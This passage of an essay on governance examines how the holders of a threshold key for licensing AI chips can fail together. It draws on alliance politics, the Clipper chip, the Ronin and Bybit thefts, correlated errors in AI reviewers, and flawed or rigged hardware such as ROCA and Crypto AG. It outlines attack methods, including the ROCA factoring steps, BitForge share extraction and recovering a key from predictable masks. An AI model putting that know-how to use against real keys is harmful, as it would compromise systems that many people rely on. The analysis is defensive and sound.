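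On most days between August 2018 and May 2022, a request to ban Huawei would have failed to get all five signatures, but by the end of that period it would have had them. Whether the delay protects a key depends on the signing procedure. If holders must all respond within a day or two, allies who agree at different times can't together produce a forgery. If a requester can keep each partial approval and wait for the rest, or can ask again every month, only the holders' final positions matter. An expiry time on requests therefore helps protect against allies as well as thieves.

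Intelligence sharing caused open friction in 2025. In July the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, barred sharing any information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with foreign governments, including the other four Five Eyes members, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025). The order did not cover operational military intelligence, as Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025) notes.

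In the autumn, Britain stopped supplying the US with intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed the US strikes on them were illegal, according to *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). The article, which relies on anonymous sources, also reports that Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to choose targets. The British embassy did not comment. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Gabbard to ask whether such reports were accurate. They also pointed out that the heads of both intelligence services in the Netherlands, which is outside the Five Eyes, had said publicly that they were sharing less. One of the heads spoke more generally of the need to watch for politicised intelligence and human rights violations.

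In most of these refusals, the United States could go ahead anyway. It invaded Iraq without Canada and sent its ships to other ports. The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks* reports American officials saying that the loss of British intelligence would not seriously undercut the Caribbean operations. With a threshold key, however, an alliance leader may be unable to act without the fifth signature. It would press much harder for that signature than the United States pressed Canada over Iraq, so the historical record probably makes the allies look more independent than they would be as key holders.

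Access to military bases is a better comparison, since an air force needs the host country's permission to use them. In July 2026 the British government allowed US forces to keep using its bases for some defensive strikes on Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Approves Continued US Use of British Bases for Some Defensive Strikes* (2026). A key holder can give similarly limited permission only if the licence can carry conditions. Otherwise it must either sign the whole request or refuse it.

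In these cases, the United States, Britain and Australia seem to form a core, with Canada and New Zealand more loosely attached. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the core would need two more holders to forge or to block. Under a 7-of-9 rule, it could block by itself, whatever Canada and New Zealand did.

### Scores for alignment

Political scientists have tried to measure alignment more systematically. Their most common measure for many years was S, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed in 1999. It compares two states' positions on N items:

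S = 1 − 2 × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / (N × d)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two states' positions on item i, and d is the largest possible difference on one item. Identical records give 1 and completely opposite records give −1. The items can be votes or alliances. For alliances, each item is another country, and a state's position is the strength of its tie to that country, usually on a scale from 0 for no alliance to 3 for a defence pact.

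S tends to be too high when most positions are the same by default. Take two states in a world of 190 others. Each has ten allies, and they have none in common. Scoring an alliance as 1 and no alliance as 0, their records differ on 20 items, so S = 1 − 2 × 20/190 = 0.79. That looks like a close friendship, yet nearly all of it comes from the 170 countries with which neither has a treaty. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, criticises S on these grounds and recommends measures that correct for chance agreement:

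A = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if each state kept its overall habits but matched them to items at random. In the example, Dₒ is 20/190 = 0.105. Each state is allied with 10/190 of the others, so Dₑ is 2 × (10/190) × (180/190) = 0.100. The corrected score is −0.06, about what chance would produce. The measure is called Cohen's kappa when Dₑ is calculated from each state's own habits, as here, and Scott's pi when it is calculated from the pooled habits of both.

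Researchers also have to decide whether to give a tie to a great power more weight than a tie to a small state. Miller's *Downloadable Dyadic Foreign Policy Similarity Data Sets* provides alliance scores with and without such weights, but Miller thinks weighting is generally a bad idea for anything after the nineteenth century.

The table illustrates how the scores work, using recent votes on five well-known UN General Assembly resolutions. A vote in favour counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and a vote against as −1. The table includes China and India for comparison.

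| Country | Gaza ceasefire, Dec 2023 | Palestinian membership, May 2024 | Israeli occupation, Sept 2024 | Ukraine, Feb 2025 | Gaza ceasefire, June 2025 | S with United States | S with New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
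| New Zealand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

On these votes, Britain is no closer to the United States than India is, and New Zealand is as close to China as to Australia. These scores are a poor basis for distributing key shares because four of the five resolutions concern Israel and the Palestinians, an issue on which the United States is often almost alone. A full year's votes would give less extreme scores. Correcting for chance agreement does not fix the problem. The United States voted against all five resolutions and New Zealand voted for all five, so Cohen's kappa between either of them and any other country in the table is exactly 0 because neither record varies.

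Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten developed a method that copes better with a changing agenda. It places each state at an ideal point θ on a single line, which roughly reflects its attitude to the US-led international order. For each resolution v, the model estimates a weight β, which captures how strongly the resolution divides states along the line, and two cut-off values. State i's vote depends on

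Z = βᵥ × θᵢ + random noise.

The state votes in favour if Z is below the lower cut-off, abstains if Z is between the two, and votes against if Z is above the upper one. The Assembly passes many near-identical resolutions year after year, and their cut-offs are kept fixed in the model, so a changed vote on one of them is treated as a change in the state. If the Assembly merely takes up more questions that isolate the United States, S would fall but the estimates should hardly move.

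In estimates up to the early 2020s, the United States is near one end of the line. Britain, Canada and Australia come next, New Zealand is somewhat nearer the middle, and China and India are on the other side. This matches most people's picture of the alliance much better than the table above does. But a single line does not easily fit a vote like the one on Ukraine in February 2025, when the United States joined Russia in opposing a text that the other four allies supported.

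Alliance treaties have the opposite weakness of changing too little. The United States has defence pacts with Britain and Canada through NATO and with Australia through ANZUS, but its guarantee to New Zealand has been suspended since 1986. A dataset of defence treaties therefore makes New Zealand look like an outsider, although its signals agency works inside the intelligence alliance every day. UKUSA is an intelligence agreement with no promise of military help, and its text was secret for 64 years. The data can also be old. Häge's *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* covers alliances up to 2012 and UN votes up to 2015, well before the quarrels of the last two years.

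### Public votes and secret signatures

The main problem is that a General Assembly vote is a very different act from signing with a key share, and fresher data would not change that. Assembly resolutions are mostly non-binding, so a government can oppose its ally there with little consequence and please voters at home. A signature that switches on a hundred thousand chips has immediate effects, and an ally that wants it may offer or threaten a great deal to get it.

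Secrecy makes it easier for a government to give in to an ally's pressure. Chrétien's refusal to join the Iraq war was public and popular, so reversing it would have been embarrassing. The usual threshold signatures do not show who signed, so a government could sign under pressure and let the public assume that another holder had done it. The exchange officers in Iraq and the interception station at Waihopai both suggest that allied governments cooperate more when their cooperation is less visible to the public. A multisignature, which shows who signed, or a log that all holders can read would make the decision somewhat more like a public vote.

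The votes can still reveal blocs that a designer had not thought of, such as groups of neighbours who coordinate their positions before each session. A sudden shift in a state's ideal point, say after a change of government, is a reason to reassess a holder that seemed independent when the key was created. High agreement after correction for chance should count as a warning, but low agreement is only weak evidence of independence, for the reasons above. For decades the US State Department has marked a short list of Assembly votes each year as important, ones on which it lobbied other governments. An ally's votes on these are better evidence than its other votes of how it responds when the US wants something.

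## Holders who answer to one authority or rely on one source of information

New Zealand could refuse its strongest ally and accept the consequences. Two agencies of one government are less free to refuse, because the same president can dismiss the heads of both. Other holders are free to refuse but all sign because they have seen the same false information. Holders can share an authority or a source of information even if they have no alliance and have never met, and a list of their names often doesn't show this.

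### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with a legal wiretap decrypt them. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the aim as giving callers more privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement.

Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and each of two escrow agents was to keep one 80-bit component of it. The key has a 0 wherever the components agree and a 1 wherever they differ. For example, the four-bit components 0110 and 1011 give the key 1101. This 2-of-2 rule hides the key from a single holder as completely as Shamir's scheme does.

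In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, and a division of the Treasury as the two agents. The president can dismiss the secretaries of both departments and the attorney general, whose department sponsored the system. The FBI was to be the first user and the NSA had developed the technology, so the whole arrangement was within the executive branch.

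The agents also relied on the same information. To get the components, an investigating agency had to certify to both agents that it had legal authority for the wiretap. The agents did not examine the case, so one false certificate could have released both components. The law normally required a judge to approve the wiretap, but the judge held no component, so the agents could have decrypted a call without that approval.

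The split protected against a thief or a bribed clerk at one agency but did very little against an order from the top. At the 5% annual risk used earlier, two independent holders would both be corrupted in 0.25% of years. If the main danger is an order from a superior they share, the risk returns to 5%, the same as with a single holder.

Many people noticed the problem at the time. The government's notice in the Federal Register records that seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals objected that the government had proposed the standard before announcing the details of the escrow system. Related comments raised concerns about the escrow agents. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to a member of Congress that a future system would have to allow private agents. According to the Crypto Museum, the chip was defunct by 1996, and an AT&T telephone encryptor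 was the only product to use it. The chip failed partly because of the choice of agents, but also because its encryption method was secret and foreign customers had little interest in telephones that the US government could tap.

If the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, held one share of an AI chip key and the Energy Department held another, the holders would not be independent, because both departments answer to the president. A court or a legislature would make a better second holder, though judges and legislators would be slow to answer requests.

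### Laws that compel a holder

A government can also give orders to holders outside it. Three laws come up often in discussions of where to keep keys.

| Law | Whom it reaches | What it can require | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act, 2018 | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Disclosure of data they control, in whatever country they store it | Needs a warrant or other legal process; creates no duty to decrypt |
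| UK Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Telecommunications operators that serve people in Britain, including foreign ones | Keeping the ability to give access to data, which can include removing encryption the operator applied | A minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve; the demand must be proportionate and feasible |
| Australia's Assistance and Access Act, 2018 | Many kinds of communications provider, including makers of software and equipment | Technical help, in some cases by building a new capability | Cannot require a systemic weakness; does not replace a warrant |

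Suppose nine holders are in nine countries, but five of them keep their shares with one American cloud provider. A US court could then seek all five shares through that company. Lawyers could dispute whether a key share is the kind of customer data the CLOUD Act covers. The provider might also have nothing useful to hand over if the shares are in HSMs that never release them and that only the customers can operate. But if the provider's staff administer the HSMs, the holders have only the legal argument to rely on.

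The CLOUD Act also allows agreements that let other countries' authorities send orders for data directly to American companies. Britain's has been in force since 2022 and Australia's since 2024, so one provider may have to answer to several governments.

Secrecy makes this worse for a threshold key, because a company that receives a British or Australian notice is generally not allowed to reveal it. Five holders could each receive a notice, believe that the other eight had not, and see no reason to replace the key.

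The three laws mostly cover access to data, and none gives a government a general power to make an independent body sign something. A separate British law from 2000 lets the authorities demand encryption keys, but it exempts keys intended only for signatures and never used for anything else. The closest American test came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open a locked iPhone. Apple would have had to write and sign a weakened version of the phone's software, since the phone accepted only software with Apple's signature. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way to open the phone. A judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request, and no appeals court settled the question.

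A government can forbid a signature much more easily than it can compel one. US sanctions law bars American companies from providing most services to sanctioned parties, so an American company with a key share could not lawfully help to license a sanctioned country's chips. A single sanctions announcement would bind every such company on the same day. Under a 7-of-9 rule, three of them would be enough to block the licence. The law might therefore do more to make holders block licences together than to make them forge licences together.

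These laws target companies, so they mostly don't reach a foreign ministry that runs its own HSM on its own territory. They can reach a ministry that rents the service, so a designer needs to know who operates each share as well as which country holds it.

### The Ronin bridge

In March 2022 thieves took about $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge, which moved funds between the Ethereum blockchain and the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from any five of the bridge's nine validators, and Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, ran four of them.

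The fifth signature came from a validator of the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game's community. In November 2021 the DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf because Sky Mavis had more traffic than it could handle. Sky Mavis and the DAO stopped using the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When the attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems three months later, they obtained four validators' keys and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw funds. The FBI attributed it to North Korean hackers.

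With a 5% risk for each party, the probability of forging would be 0.000033 if all nine validators were independent. If one company runs four of them, an attacker needs that company and any one of the other five, which gives

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.0113,

or about one in 88. The permission removed the need for anyone else and raised the probability to 0.05. So most of the protection had gone before November 2021, and the permission made forging about four times as likely again.

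Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold from five to eight and planning to add validators run by others. Under an 8-of-9 rule, any two validators can block every withdrawal, and Sky Mavis had four, so it could do this alone. That was probably acceptable for a company mainly worried about another theft, but the same arrangement for an AI chip key would let one party switch off the chips by refusing to sign.

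An ownership register would have shown Sky Mavis's four Ronin validators but not the fifth, which it could also make sign. A more useful list would name, for each share, every person and system that can make it sign, and the date each permission expires. Holders of a chip key would have a strong reason to grant such permissions. A small state's ministry, faced with thousands of licence requests a second, might well pay a contractor to handle them. If five of the nine holders hired the same contractor, an attacker who broke into that one company could obtain five signatures, as happened with Sky Mavis in March 2022.

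### The internet's root key

The best-known shared key in public use protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The DNSSEC extension adds signatures so computers can check whether an address is genuine. The chain of signatures ends at a single key for the root of the system, called the key signing key. That key signs a second one, which the company Verisign uses every day to sign the root's records.

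PTI, an ICANN affiliate, operates the root key under the name IANA. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate an HSM that contains the key, and five of seven other volunteers to rebuild the key that protects the backups. All of them must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each of the two sites has its own seven officers, so there are 21 places including the seven other volunteers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists former members from countries including Benin, Burkina Faso, Portugal, Russia and Uruguay.

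The other layers are less varied.

| Layer | Arrangement in late 2026 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who activate the key | 3-of-7 at each site | Several countries, separate employers |
| Volunteers who can restore backups | 5-of-7 | Several countries, separate employers |
| Operator | PTI, under contract to ICANN | One organisation |
| Sites | Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California | Far apart, but in one country |
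| HSMs | Thales Luna for the new key, Keyper for the old one | Two makers, soon one |
| Signing computer | The same system image at both sites | One |

ICANN changed its HSMs this year. The maker of the old Keyper devices was ending production, and ICANN could not export the key to another maker's HSM, so it had to create a new key on the new devices, according to its *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024). The new key began signing on 11 October 2026, and ICANN is due to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. ICANN plans to destroy the last Keyper devices later in 2027.

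Verisign faced the same end of production and also chose Thales. Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that Verisign would sign the root zone with a Thales device from July 2025. Two separate operators thus depend on one manufacturer, and a defect in its products could affect both. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) cites a study that stressed HSM diversity. It also notes that the rules now accept a wider range of certified devices.

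The new devices also weakened the separation between the sites, which used to depend partly on cryptography and now depends on locks. With the Keypers, each site had its own activation credentials. With the Thales devices, both sites have identical credentials, so in principle cards from Virginia and California could be combined to make up the required three. ICANN accepts this because each officer has the key to a safe-deposit box at only one site.

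The officers' cards stay inside the facility, along with everything else needed to activate an HSM. Each officer holds only a key to a box in a building that someone else runs. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel, several officers sent their box keys to IANA staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The response was sensible and the staff acted openly, but the operator had physical control of every layer for that ceremony.

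Publicity is one of the main safeguards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), from February in California, and *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), from April in Virginia, include camera footage, annotated scripts and computer logs. With these records, it would be hard for a few insiders to use the key without leaving a trace. The scheme offers much less protection against a US authority that acts openly, because ICANN, PTI, Verisign and both buildings are under American jurisdiction. A Uruguayan officer could object publicly but could not stop a court order in Virginia.

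At the April ceremony the officers approved signatures for July to September, so a refusal would not have taken effect for about two months, and the operator could have used its emergency procedures in that time. If a chip key signed daily licences, the other holders would have only days to respond.

The root key can also be replaced. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key was first published in January 2025, 21 months before it began signing, and much of the software that relies on it updates automatically. The key in Petrie's chips is permanent, so a poor choice of holders would last as long as the chips.

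### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, several authorised people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from its reserves, using a web interface from Safe, a company that makes software for wallets with several signers. Attackers had got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the interface so that it showed the expected transfer, while the message the signers approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers' own devices did not display that message in a form that made the difference obvious. None of the signers had delegated their authority or had their keys stolen. The attackers took about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then, and the FBI again blamed North Korea.

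Everyone who signed was a corrupted holder, although all of them meant well. More signers would not have helped if they had looked at the same screen. Let c be the probability that the shared interface is compromised, and P the probability of forging by other means. The total is then

c + (1 − c) × P.

With c at 1% and a 5-of-9 rule among otherwise independent holders, this comes to 0.01003, about 300 times the figure without the interface. Requiring all nine holders reduces it only to 0.01.

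Limiting how many holders use any one interface does help. If at most k − 1 of them rely on it, a false display cannot by itself lead to k signatures. The other n − k + 1 holders (five under a 5-of-9 rule) must check the message by separate means, such as another supplier's software on a separate computer. A single careful signer is enough only if everyone's signature is required, or if the others stop when one of them raises a doubt.

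A holder of an AI chip key could read a licence request correctly and still not know whether to sign it, because the random number in the request contains no information about where the chip is, who owns it or what it will compute. The holders would have to learn that elsewhere, perhaps from a register of chips, a location service or an inspectorate. If there is only one register, whoever can alter it can get every honest holder to sign.

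Governments made this mistake, with far more at stake, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and his story reached both American and British assessments. He later admitted that he had made it up. Analysts in two countries who agree about such a report can seem to confirm it independently, even though they rely on the same source.

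### Holders who consult AI models

With so many licences to sign, holders would probably let AI models screen the requests. Tests of how much models from different companies differ have not been very encouraging, so nine holders using models from nine companies might be wrong to feel safe from a Bybit-style failure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair from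 different companies agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. A shared origin may not appear on any list, just as the old permission at Ronin did not.

These percentages do not apply directly to a signing decision, because two models that are both wrong necessarily agree when the only answers are approve and refuse. Someone designing a key scheme needs to know how often the models are wrong together, and two papers from 2026 measured that.

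*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. By a standard statistical measure, the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Human annotators were not independent either, but by the same measure their votes were equivalent to four to six independent ones.

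*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used questions with more definite answers. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. As with the blocs of holders earlier, the correlations between pairs did not show how likely a large joint failure was. Because the count is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models. Newer models would presumably solve more of these problems, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect their remaining errors to be less alike.

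The same tendency could block legitimate requests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Any sound method would no doubt have rejected many of them, but an applicant whom the models misjudged had few other employers to try.

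Jun He and Deying Yu, of the company OpenKedge, have proposed approval systems that take these ties into account, though their evidence is weaker than their theory. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, they tested a prototype on invented requests to change computer systems. A single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe requests and a group of copies of one model approved 21.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. A group with different models and specialist roles approved only 0.3%, or about two in 600 trials. However, that group also had vetoes and weighted votes, which may account for part of this large improvement, and the researchers wrote and labelled the scenarios themselves. When they simulated perfectly correlated errors, the varied group approved 8.4% of the unsafe requests.

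*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) suggests counting the smallest number of faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve a request, rather than the number of reviewers. If three of five reviewers must approve and one outdated data feed reaches three of them, that number is one. It was also one at Ronin and at Bybit. Adding reviewers without raising the threshold cannot increase the number, and finding a hidden link between reviewers can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If five approvals are required and no fault reaches more than two reviewers, it takes at least three faults to reach enough of them.

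He and Yu illustrate the idea with simulated reviewers. When all three received the same false evidence, the group approved 97.3% of unsafe requests with one model and 96.8% with three. When only one reviewer received it, the group with a single model approved 6.7%. These results follow from the probabilities programmed into the simulation, so they are not evidence about real models. The comparison also leaves out faults in the model itself, which Kim and colleagues, Kohli and Chen found to be common. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them. Until someone runs such a test, it seems wise to vary both the models and the evidence.

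Honest mistakes also affect the choice of threshold. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, allow for f malicious participants, up to e honest ones who approve the same bad request, and up to u honest ones who fail to approve a good one. With n participants, the threshold k then has to satisfy

f + e < k ≤ n − f − u.

A further condition, k > (n + f)/2, prevents two conflicting approvals but matters less for a chip licence. The limits e and u hold only with a stated probability, and the paper's figures for them are invented.

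If a chip key has nine holders, one of them malicious, and a shared AI error could mislead five of the others, the threshold must be at least seven to block a bad request. A good request that the malicious holder refuses can then succeed if one honest holder's model also wrongly refuses it, but not if two do. If the holders used more varied models and evidence, so that a single error could mislead only two of them, a threshold of four would be enough to block the bad request, and a good request could succeed despite four wrongful refusals by honest holders.

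## Holders who use the same chips, security modules or algorithms

Nine holders could belong to nine rival governments, hire separate contractors and check each request against separate evidence, but still keep their key shares in devices from one company. A flaw in those devices could corrupt all nine holders at once, even if every official was honest and careful. Diplomats would probably spend much more time choosing the holders than examining the suppliers, which are also harder to trace.

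### The supply chain of a key share

A key share in an HSM depends on a series of products and services, and each can fail for all its users together.

| Stage | What a fault could do | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Make random numbers predictable, or let power use or timing reveal the share | Users of any product with that chip, whatever its brand |
| Fabrication | Add a hidden circuit that leaks secrets | Users of chips from the affected production runs |
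| HSM assembly and delivery | Put altered devices in place of genuine ones | Buyers of one model, or of one shipment |
| Firmware and cryptographic library | Create weak keys, or export a share after a malicious update | Users of that version, often on several models |
| Threshold-signing software | Let one participant extract the other participants' shares | All holders of the key who run it |
| Certification laboratory | Approve any of these faults | Users of every product that relies on the certificate |

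An HSM's firmware can change after purchase. The device normally accepts only updates signed by its maker, so whoever controls the maker's signing key has some power over every customer's device. Many HSMs limit this power by requiring the customer's staff to approve an update, or by erasing the stored keys when certain parts change. Holders can also install updates on different dates, though those who wait stay exposed longer to the flaws the update fixes.

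Holders need compatible software to sign together, and the simplest way to get it is to use the same library, so this shared dependence is easy to overlook. In August 2023, researchers at Fireblocks, a company that protects cryptocurrency keys, disclosed flaws they called BitForge in widely used software for threshold ECDSA. The flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers. Some of the programs did not check whether a number from another participant had the required form. A single corrupted participant could send a badly formed number, watch how the others responded over a series of signatures, and work out the whole key, even though the protocols were designed to tolerate k − 1 corrupted holders.

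### How few suppliers there are

So few companies make general-purpose HSMs that a merger between two of them worried competition authorities. In December 2018, the European Commission allowed the French company Thales to buy its rival Gemalto only on condition that Thales sell its existing HSM business, which the American company Entrust bought in 2019. Utimaco, in Germany, is another well-known maker. Renting an HSM from a cloud company does not necessarily widen the choice, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all used modules from the American manufacturer Marvell in their services.

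The evidence is better for the chips inside security products because of Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate products and governments certify them. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced references among the documents of all 5,394 products certified by November 2023. It found that more than a tenth of these products relied on the security of about a dozen chips. The ten chips with the widest reach affected 23% of smart cards with a valid certificate. These shares are approximate because a program sorted the references with roughly 90% accuracy.

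In 15 clusters of linked products, the researchers also checked by hand what each reference to the most-used product meant. In 69% of cases, the later product contained the earlier one as a component. A serious flaw in the most-used product could therefore spread to most of its cluster, although some products might not use the flawed function.

Chips with a wider reach also tended to have higher security ratings. This is reasonable, since a careful manufacturer will choose a well-tested chip. But nine holders who choose carefully and separately may well end up with the same chip.

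### ROCA

An Infineon chip had the widest reach, with 77 other products relying on it directly or indirectly. It came with a software library that created weak keys. Czech and Slovak researchers discovered the flaw, known as ROCA, in early 2017.

It concerns RSA, an older signature and encryption system. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can work out the primes has the private key. Finding large primes by trial and error is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a faster method. As Nemec, Sys and colleagues explain in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, every prime p from the library had the form

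p = k × M + (65537ᵃ modulo M),

where M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen primes, and only k and a vary. For the shortest keys, each prime should have had 256 unpredictable binary digits, but k and a supplied only 99.

An attack works as follows:

1. The attacker divides N by M. If the remainder is a power of 65537, the key almost certainly came from this library. The test takes microseconds.
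2. The attacker replaces M with a smaller number that divides it, which leaves far fewer possible values of 65537ᵃ to try.
3. Each value is a guess at the remainder when p is divided by the smaller number. If the guess is right, a method published by Don Coppersmith in 1996 can find the rest of p.

All this requires only the public key. The *ROCA* disclosure (2017) put the cost of breaking a 2048-bit key, then the most common size, at no more than about $40,000 in rented computing.

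Infineon sold chips to many other manufacturers, so the weak keys appeared in products from many brands. Nemec and colleagues found them in 10 of 41 laptop models and in thousands of keys for encrypted email. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the worldwide total at a billion chips or more, and lists identity documents from ten other places, including Spain, Brazil and Malaysia. Nemec and colleagues more cautiously estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

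According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's information security agency certified the function as part of the library, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification, and that the rules gave extra credit for keeping a design hard to obtain. This discouraged outside scrutiny that might have found the flaw years earlier. The security company RSA argues in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) that evaluators check whether a product carries out a function securely, and that the evaluation never covered whether the function itself was sound. On that account, the laboratory did its job, but its certificate covered less than many customers assumed.

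An earlier failure of this kind came from a faulty random number generator in Taiwanese government smart cards. Bernstein et al. broke 184 keys from the cards, which both the manufacturer and the certification authority had advertised as certified.

Estonia was badly exposed because its citizens use identity cards to sign documents and vote online. In June 2017 an Austrian health-care provider's warning went to all EU members. It named two card products and the company that had put them together, but not Infineon. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) later traced the two products to two certified chips, and from there to more than a hundred other products. The Estonian card was not among them because it contained a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only around the start of September, shortly before local elections.

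About 800,000 cards were affected, and in November the government suspended the certificates on 760,000 of them, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Cardholders had updated around 330,000 within a month, many from home. They could do this because the cards also contained software for elliptic-curve signatures, which did not have the flaw. The authority later acknowledged that Estonia would have suffered much more if the cards had contained only one cryptographic library.

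Suppose the nine holders of a 5-of-9 multisignature had each created a 2048-bit RSA key on such a chip. An attacker could have recovered any five of the private keys for at most $200,000 in computing time, without access to an HSM or contact with a holder. The holders would not have noticed until the forged signature appeared.

### Crypto AG

ROCA was apparently an accident, but Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments, deliberately weakened its products. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used classified histories of the operation to report that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The Germans sold their stake in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

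More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment over the decades, including India and Pakistan. These two fought a war in 1971, and no measure of alliances or votes would have grouped them as a bloc, yet American codebreakers could read the traffic of both. In the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded reportedly came from the company's machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's Western links.

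The NSA helped design some of the machines so that their output looked random in ordinary tests but was much easier for its own codebreakers to solve. A dishonest HSM maker could do something similar with the random masks that protect key shares during signing. In the earlier example, the key was 11, c was 3, and two holders used the masks 7 and 2 to produce the signature 8. A maker who could predict both masks would subtract their sum from the signature, which gives 8 − 9 = −1, or 16 modulo 17. This equals 3 times the key modulo 17, and the only number from 0 to 16 that fits is 11. The maker would have the whole key from one published signature, even though the signature was valid and the HSMs had never revealed a share.

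If one of the two signers had used another company's HSM, the maker could have predicted only one mask, and the signature would have revealed nothing. So this attack fails as long as every group of signers includes at least one honest device. Under a k-of-n rule, that means at most k − 1 holders can buy from the same dishonest maker.

Many customers had chosen Crypto AG because they assumed that a company in neutral Switzerland would be neutral too. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the weak machines since 1993. That same month, the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec, one of Crypto AG's main Swiss competitors, had also sold manipulated devices. A government that bought from both firms for safety could have received rigged machines from each.

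A holder's supplier can therefore give an outside party access to the holder's share. If seven of nine states bought HSMs from a company that an intelligence agency secretly owned, the agency would in effect have seven shares. States that build their own HSMs avoid this, but few have the expertise, and a homemade device is more likely to contain accidental flaws.

### The Liquid Network

Liquid is a network for moving bitcoin quickly between exchanges and traders. Users deposit bitcoin in return for tokens on Liquid, and 15 member companies guard the deposits. Releasing deposits requires signatures from any 11 members, so 11 members could forge a release and five could block one. Blockstream, the company that developed Liquid, supplied the members' HSMs and the software they run.

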